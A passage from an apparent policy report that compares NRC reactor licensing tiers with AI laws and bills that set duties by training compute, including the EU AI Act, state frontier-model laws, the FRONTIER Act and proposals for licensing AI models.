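| Hearing required even if nobody objects | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review by expert committee | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| General Design Criteria | No | No | No | Yes, if water-cooled |
| Accident dose limit used for siting | 1 rem | 1 rem | 25 rem | 25 rem |
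| Emergency planning | Category up to 100 W | Category from 100 kW to 2 MW | Category above 2 MW | Zones of about 10 and 50 miles |
| Routine inspection | Two-year cycle | Two-year cycle | One-year cycle | Inspectors based at the plant |
| Liability insurance the owner must buy | None | None | None | $500 million |

The NRC must hold a hearing before it permits construction of a test or power reactor, even if nobody opposes the project. For a noncommercial research reactor, it holds a hearing only if it sees a public interest in one or if someone the reactor could affect successfully requests one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside engineers and scientists, reviews applications for test and power reactors and reports to the NRC, but a college's research reactor doesn't need this review.

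The General Design Criteria are minimum design requirements for water-cooled power plants. They don't apply to NIST's reactor, even though it is in the class that needs a hearing and a committee review. Research and test reactors must keep radiation doses to staff and the public within limits, in normal operation and in accidents, but designers have a good deal of freedom in how they do this. The NRC publishes guidance on acceptable methods and accepts alternatives that achieve the same result.

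The owner of a research or test reactor analyses a "maximum hypothetical accident", a release of fission products worse than any the NRC considers credible. For a low-power reactor with plate-shaped fuel, the owner usually assumes that some of the plates lose their cladding. For a high-power reactor such as NIST's, the usual assumption is that some of the plates melt, which releases more fission products. For a reactor with rod-shaped fuel, such as Reed's, the accident described in the guidance is the failure of a single rod's cladding in air.

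A power company has to analyse far more than the operator of a teaching reactor does. It has to show that emergency cooling would work after a large pipe break, and plan for events worse than the plant was designed to handle. According to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), accident studies for large water-cooled plants often need sophisticated methods to estimate how likely different failures are.

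NRC guidance on emergency planning sorts research and test reactors into four categories by power. A reactor above 2 megawatts needs an emergency team that can work around the clock for a long period, but a 100-watt reactor doesn't. A power plant needs plans to protect people from a radioactive plume out to about 10 miles, and to protect food and water out to about 50 miles.

When Adams wrote, an NRC inspector spent two weeks a year at a reactor of 2 megawatts or more and one week at a smaller one, and usually examined more records at the larger reactor. Reed's reactor is 50,000 times as powerful as Idaho State's, but the NRC inspects both on a two-year cycle.

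**Insurance.** According to Adams, the owner of a research reactor must carry $1 million of insurance for a reactor of up to 10 kilowatts, $1.5 million for up to 1 megawatt and $2.5 million for up to 10 megawatts. Nonprofit colleges and federal agencies are exempt, and the government covers much of their liability instead. The owner of a large power reactor must buy $500 million of cover and contribute to an industry fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance pays.

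Adams's historical figures show that the NRC set much higher fees and fines for power reactors than for research and test reactors. In fiscal year 2015, a research or test reactor that owed the annual fee paid $83,500, while a power reactor paid $5,030,000, about 60 times as much. Nonprofit colleges paid no annual fee. The basic fine for a violation was $7,000 for a research reactor, $14,000 for a test reactor and $140,000 for a power reactor.

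The NRC's fees rise much more slowly than reactor power. For a 300-kilowatt reactor, the 2015 fee came to about $278,000 per megawatt, compared with less than $1,700 for a typical power plant. The NRC sets fees to recover its costs, and overseeing even a very small reactor takes staff time.

Some duties hardly change with a reactor's size, because every reactor depends on somebody who can control a chain reaction. Anyone who operates a research reactor, including the undergraduates at Reed, has to pass a written examination and a practical test that the NRC prepares. The licence lasts six years and is valid only for that reactor. Operators then take a practical test every year and a written one every two years.

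Security requirements depend mainly on the type and amount of nuclear material on the site, because a thief would want the fuel and even a low-power reactor can hold material worth stealing. The NRC therefore classifies each reactor separately by power for most accident risks, by fuel for theft, and by the owner's business for some of the licensing procedure.

### The trade between location and dose

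Most research reactors in the United States are on college campuses, some inside engineering buildings. The NRC's siting regulations require test and power reactors to be some distance from the public, but it has no specific siting regulations for research reactors. In return, a research reactor must meet a much lower limit on the radiation dose that a member of the public could receive from its worst assumed accident.

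Radiation dose is measured in rem. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources combined. For a power plant, the limit is 25 rem to a person who stands at the edge of the site for the worst two hours of the accident. When Adams wrote, the accident limit for a research reactor was 0.1 rem, which was also the limit for a year of normal operation and 1/250 of the power plant limit.

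In December 2024, the NRC raised the accident dose limit for research reactors tenfold, to 1 rem, because it had concluded that a limit meant for everyday operation was too strict for an unlikely accident. One rem is also the dose at which Environmental Protection Agency guidance starts to recommend that people shelter or evacuate. The new limit is still 25 times lower than the limit for a power plant, so campus reactors can still be located freely.

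Suppose the worst assumed accident would give someone at the boundary a dose of 5 rem. A power plant would easily meet its dose limit, but a research reactor would exceed its own, and its designer would have to reduce the power, use less fuel or build a tighter enclosure. A power company can also buy more land, because the dose falls with distance. That is seldom possible on a campus, where the nearest member of the public may be on the other side of a wall, so the reactor itself must be unable to release much.

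The NRC stresses that these limits are benchmarks for design, not doses it would accept in a real emergency. The calculations use deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the weather and the reactor's behaviour, and they assume that nobody takes shelter.

### Part 53 and Part 57

Companies that wanted to build small commercial reactors long had to use Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations, whose requirements for power plants assume large, water-cooled designs. A new alternative, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. The NRC (2026) called it the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. Part 53 is open to reactors of any technology and size. Applicants use an analysis of the plant's risks to justify much of its design and operation, so requirements are graded within each application instead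 of by a fixed power threshold.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed an even lighter route, Part 57, for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and for other reactors with comparable risks. The proposal has two entry tests, one for the dose from an accident and one for the amount of fuel. The agency decided against defining the tier by thermal power, reasoning that a design that shuts down and cools itself without pumps or operators could be safe at a higher power than one that depends on them.

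The dose test uses the same 1 rem as the research reactor limit. An applicant has to show that the most exposed person outside the site would receive less than that in an accident, without any protective action and with one piece of safety equipment out of order. It can base the calculation on either of two accidents:

- **The maximum hypothetical accident** is the one research reactors use. The applicant doesn't need a detailed study of how the release might happen.
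- **The maximum credible accident** leaves out events that the applicant can show to be physically unrealistic. It takes more analysis but usually gives a smaller release.

The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries because their owners chose different methods. An applicant that does extra analysis may need less land and may be able to apply the strictest standards to fewer components.

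The NRC points out that even a large water-cooled plant could pass the dose test if its site were big enough, so the second test limits the thorium, uranium and plutonium in the reactor to 10 tonnes in total. Less fuel means less decay heat and less material that could escape, which gives some protection against accidents worse than any the applicant has analysed.

To choose the 10-tonne limit, the NRC calculated how much fuel a range of designs would hold. The large water-cooled reactors held 71 to 154 tonnes at the start of an operating cycle, one large molten-salt design held about 43, and none of the others held more than 9.3. A limit of 20 or 30 tonnes would therefore have sorted these designs the same way. Unlike the 1958 thresholds, this limit has a published derivation, but it is based on a gap between existing designs, not on a calculation of the point at which a core becomes dangerous.

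Fuel mass is also an imperfect measure of hazard. The amounts of decay heat and fission products in a reactor depend on its power and how long it has run, so a compact core at high power can be more hazardous than a heavier one at low power. The NRC asked the public whether it should use a performance test instead, such as a limit on how fast the core would heat up if no heat could escape.

A design that passes both tests must also have six attributes. The reactor has to reduce its own power as it heats up, stay cool passively after shutdown, retain its fission products and have durable shielding. It also needs controls on radioactive discharges, and physical protection built into the design where possible.

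A successful applicant would avoid many of the requirements for a large power plant. It would have no emergency planning zone and probably no resident inspector, and it could choose a quality assurance programme from those the industry has approved. It could also redefine some regulatory terms to suit its design if it provided a justification. The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, if construction and any hearing go smoothly. Under certain conditions, a company that repeats an approved design could begin construction before it has a permit.

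The owner would still need an emergency plan and arrangements with local responders, and the advisory committee would still review the novel parts of each design. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the agency and the industry between $3.8 billion and $11.8 billion, depending on the discount rate.

The NRC modelled much of Part 57 on its rules for research reactors, as some of the companies and groups it consulted had asked. But Part 57 reactors would be commercial, and the instruction in section 104(c) to regulate as little as possible doesn't apply to them. Congress accepted lighter rules for research partly because research has public value. Lighter rules for a microreactor that sells electricity have to be justified by low risk and by the more recent instructions from Congress and the President to license such reactors faster.

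### What has become final

President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, with final rules due by November 2026. The agency has finished only some of them. Part 53, which Congress had asked for earlier, is in force. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect in May. It keeps the compulsory hearing but no longer requires the presiding officer to make certain environmental findings, so the NRC can hold the hearing earlier, when it is less likely to delay a licence. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government-authorised demonstration reactors.

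Part 57 is still a proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, compiles its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) from the NRC's website. The September update lists 26 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule, two months after the President's deadline.

The timeline set a date of 26 February 2027 for the largest remaining change, which the NRC made public in July 2026. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) describes a 553-page proposal covering licensing, safety oversight and siting that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Parts 50, 52 and 100 among the regulations it would amend. Part 100 contains the siting criteria for power and test reactors, so the proposal would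 affect both large and small plants.

Congress has been changing the law at the same time. In November 2026 the House passed six nuclear bills, including one on licensing hearings and one on the advisory committee, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. The American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* explains that the hearings bill would let the NRC skip a hearing that nobody has asked for. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the President signed on 3 December, contains four nuclear bills, by the count in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*.

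### The dispute over looser rules

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that the NRC should match its rules to the consequences of an accident. If a reactor cannot release enough radioactivity to harm people nearby, applying a requirement written for more dangerous plants adds cost without making anybody safer. The cost also matters more to a small plant, which has less income to cover it because it sells less electricity.

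The NRC's survey of reactor fuel supports the physical part of this argument. The heaviest core among the small reactors holds about an eighth as much fuel as the lightest core among the large water-cooled reactors. The campus reactors are a limited precedent because many of them run for only a few hours at a time and hold little radioactive material, whereas a commercial microreactor would run almost continuously. A 20-megawatt microreactor would have more in common with the NIST reactor, where some fuel was damaged in a 2021 accident, than with Reed's.

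In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that the same reforms, driven by the rush to supply electricity to AI data centres, are weakening the thresholds that keep nuclear power safe. They attribute the pressure for change to the demand for power, not to new evidence that the old requirements were excessive.

The two sides differ most on how far to trust an accident analysis before there is much operating experience to check it against. Part 57 would give lighter duties to an applicant whose own calculation, reviewed by the NRC, shows a low dose. If that calculation leaves out a possible accident, the reactor will be in the wrong tier and have no emergency planning zone. The fuel limit is a cruder test but a more robust one, because it reduces the harm from an accident even when the analysis is wrong.

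The number of reactors also matters, because the NRC designed Part 57 for reactors that companies would build in large quantities, possibly near towns, military bases or factories. An accident at any one of them might have small consequences, but an accident is more likely among a thousand reactors than at one, and all of them could share a design flaw. The entry tests apply to each reactor separately and set no limit on the risk from the whole fleet.

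The Breakthrough Institute's argument is a good reason for lighter rules on reactors with little radioactive material to release. It gives much less support to changes that also affect large plants, such as the hearing rule and parts of the July proposal. Guerra and Khlaaf's concern applies more strongly to those changes, because an accident at a large plant could still do as much harm as before.

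Their concern applies most directly to the NRC's radiation standards. The President's order told the agency to reconsider its assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and its principle that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC published a proposal on radiation protection in July 2026, and the final version was expected in February 2027, according to the September timeline. A change to the assumed harm from a given dose could affect the limits for every tier, from the 5-watt reactor in Idaho to the largest power plants, whereas moving a small reactor into a lighter tier affects only that reactor and its neighbours.

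## Which AI laws and bills set duties by training compute?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that set duties by training compute, although the New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. A bill in Congress would add national rules and block much of the states' legislation. The oldest compute threshold for AI, in President Biden's executive order, dates from October 2023, while the NRC has kept its 10-megawatt threshold since 1958.

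### The first American thresholds

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry. A company that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because of concern that a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

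The order also applied to owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that peak speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would take about a month.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State laws use its 10^26 figure but not its biological threshold. They cover only models trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task, so they don't cover a specialised biological model, however much compute was used to train it. EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology company, used about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3, ten times the order's biological threshold.

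California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

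Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a bill the next year that focused more on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticised but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models.

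### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act grades uses and models separately, much as the FAA grades operations and designs separately. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, based on what an AI system is used for. The Act bans practices such as social scoring, sets strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and imposes few or no duties on most other systems. Training compute matters only in the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

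Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count, because its abilities are too narrow.

The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

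Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

The provider of an upper-tier model must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

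Developers can contest the presumption. Suppose a developer trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It still has to notify the Commission, but it can attach evidence, such as poor benchmark results, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. When the Commission places a model below the threshold in the upper tier, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

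The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

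The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect just before the enforcement powers did. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed many duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later and clarified the AI Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of the eight changes Orrick lists affects the compute thresholds.

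### Three states, one pair of thresholds

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The main American threshold is ten times the EU's. Meta's largest Llama 3 model falls between the two, so Meta would owe no duties for it under the three state laws. The EU also applies its presumption regardless of company size, so a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Europe owes the same upper-tier duties as Google would.

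Some duties apply to every frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report contains very little about safety. It covers the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the company. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

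A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

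California's law came first. It takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

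New York reached the same thresholds after rewriting its bill. An earlier State Senate text defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including more than $5 million on at least one frontier model. It also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten Act uses revenue instead of compute spending and has no such ban. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial services department (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office can add reporting requirements, so developers' duties in New York may grow without another vote of the legislature.

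Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require annual independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the audits and the framework duty on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the other provisions. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish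 a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it and pass the audit.

The definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. In all three states, the provision on unauthorised access covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a dangerous model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, that provision would not require a report.

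The state attorney general brings the main enforcement cases, and members of the public cannot sue for violations (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). The main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face those fines.

Although the law focuses on the largest companies, *California SB 53* (2025), the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of it, includes a finding by the legislature that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

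### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It used the states' $500 million revenue test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers above that level would have had to publish frameworks and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. The draft also called for audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

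Most of the controversy was about a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the existing minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the revenue test with one that combines revenue and spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three classes of developer, and each higher class also has the duties of those below it:

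- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. They must publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year.
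- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would classify some companies quite differently from the state laws. Suppose a start-up earns $30 million a year, spends $2 billion over three years and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would be an ordinary frontier developer in California but a large one under the FRONTIER Act. A retailer that has $50 billion in annual revenue, trains a similar model and spends $700 million on AI over three years would be a large frontier developer in California but in the lowest class under the federal bill.

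Under both approaches, the stricter duties apply only to a developer that exceeds every limit. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world and keep the lighter state duties. In aviation, an aeroplane that exceeds any one of Part 23's limits falls under Part 25, so a heavy aeroplane cannot avoid Part 25 by having few seats.

The verification organisations would check whether a developer follows its framework and safeguards and, unlike the Illinois audits, whether these are adequate. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It sets no numerical target comparable to the FAA's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

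The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give the organisations a strong reason to report problems even though the developer pays them.

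The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, even if no one was hurt, and so would any loss of control of the model.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The restriction is narrower than the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, but it covers most of the content of the three state laws.

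LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Carson objects that Congress has been slow to act on technology and that the states have filled the gap. The dispute is partly about how much a single national rule would require. The FRONTIER Act would subject the largest developers to stricter oversight than any state does, which makes the loss of state authority easier to defend than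 under a weak federal law.

### The laws and the bill compared

| Law or bill | Trigger measure and threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicator), and able to generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documents, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
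| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Also notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
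| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2027 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | Same as New York |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | More than 10^26 operations; higher classes by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Transparency and incident reports; then framework and audit; then continuous outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

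The penalties differ more than the duties do. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large under the state laws, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million.

### No licence before release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2028 and releases it in the EU and all three states. It must have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It then tests the model, prepares its documents and publishes a transparency report by the day of release. An auditor checks its compliance once a year. The company doesn't need an official's approval to release the model.

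The most powerful AI models face lighter approval requirements than some smaller products in aviation and nuclear power. A manufacturer of two-seat training aeroplanes under Part 23 normally needs a type certificate before it can sell a new design. Reed College needs a licence for a 250-kilowatt reactor that an undergraduate can operate.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are a little like licences, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. But the statement only identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and a developer can file one without showing that its model is safe. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

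The closest precedent in aviation is the light-sport tier, but its manufacturers declare compliance with standards the FAA has accepted, while the state AI laws have each large developer write the framework it must follow. The FAA's early trouble with self-declaration is a good argument for the audits in Illinois, though audits cannot make up for a lack of agreed standards.

New York's legislature explains in the Act why it chose disclosure. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave the public consistent or sufficient information. Compulsory publication lets outsiders compare companies and lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own commitments. It also gives governments information they would need to write technical standards later.

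The European Commission can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas applicants for a type certificate or a reactor licence bear the burden of proof themselves.

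## What would a licensing ladder for AI models look like?

Under current law, a company can release its most capable model without anyone's permission. Several proposals would require developers of powerful models to persuade a regulator first. The proposals differ on where that duty should begin and whether some models are too dangerous to license at all.

### When to require a licence

Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already use licensing. Companies in these industries need government permission before they start a risky activity, report regularly to the regulator and follow safety rules. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest AI work, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. In 2023, they thought licensing the models available then could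 burden developers more than the risks justified.

Their weaker measures come in two steps. Companies could follow voluntary standards, perhaps with outside certification. A government could then make the standards compulsory and give an authority the power to inspect companies, and to fine and publicly name those that break the standards. The authority would still act mostly after a violation.

A licence could cover deployment, development or both. A deployment licence would resemble the approval a drug needs before its maker can sell it. Anderljung and colleagues think this may be inadequate for a very dangerous model, because thieves could steal it before release and the developer might already be using it internally. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They cite the special certificate that experimental aircraft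 need before test flights as a precedent for regulating research itself.

They name no compute threshold for a licence, and they warn against licensing before regulators have good tests, agreed standards and enough expert staff. Otherwise, early mistakes could become fixed in the rules, or officials could come to depend on the companies they oversee.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how existing duties could grow into a licence. A developer would first notify the government of any training run above a threshold, which was 10^26 FLOP at the time. Later it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders and operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run. Similarly, the duty to share test results could become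 a requirement to get permission before releasing the model. Under Belfield's proposal, a company that refused oversight could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

### Aguirre's five tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets out the most detailed set of tiers. It sorts models mainly by three traits and uses compute to set a ceiling:

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
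- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, handles tasks nobody specifically trained it for and learns new ones well.
- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
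| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case keeping the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent off-switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
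| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so both belong in RT-1. MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, is strong in both, so it belongs in at least RT-2. MuZero would therefore need registration, an approved safety case and outside audits, while GPT-4 might need none of these. The traits track danger only loosely. Aguirre partly allows for this by suggesting a higher tier for especially risky specialised systems, such as one with expertise in virology.

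RT-2 may also contain almost no frontier systems. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable, general system that people can't make autonomous, and a system that they could easily make autonomous already counts as strong in autonomy. The leading AI agents of late 2026 arguably have all three traits, which would put them in RT-3.

Below the ceiling, developers would still report the compute behind any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. That operating speed corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and the ceiling on operating speed to about 100,000. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no existing model had reached the training ceiling. It is only twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and some newer models whose developers have not disclosed their compute may exceed it.

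Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than the European Commission does. If a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller one, Aguirre includes the teacher's training compute in the smaller model's total. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train the teacher and 3 × 10^26 to train the smaller model. Aguirre's total for the smaller model is 1.1 × 10^27, which is over the ceiling. The Commission would leave out the teacher's training and count only 3 × 10^26.

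New regulation takes years, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers of systems with all three traits would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that its compute was below a limit set at no more than a tenth of the ceilings.

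### An aircraft-style certificate

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type-certification process for a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would apply to models whose developers plan to use more than 10^26 FLOP, though the agency could also apply it to a smaller model with a novel design.

Suppose a company plans to train an assistant with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the assistant will be able to use websites on customers' behalf. The company reports the planned compute, then applies for a **training authorisation**. The application describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also includes predictions, with margins of error, of how well the model will perform at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before training begins.

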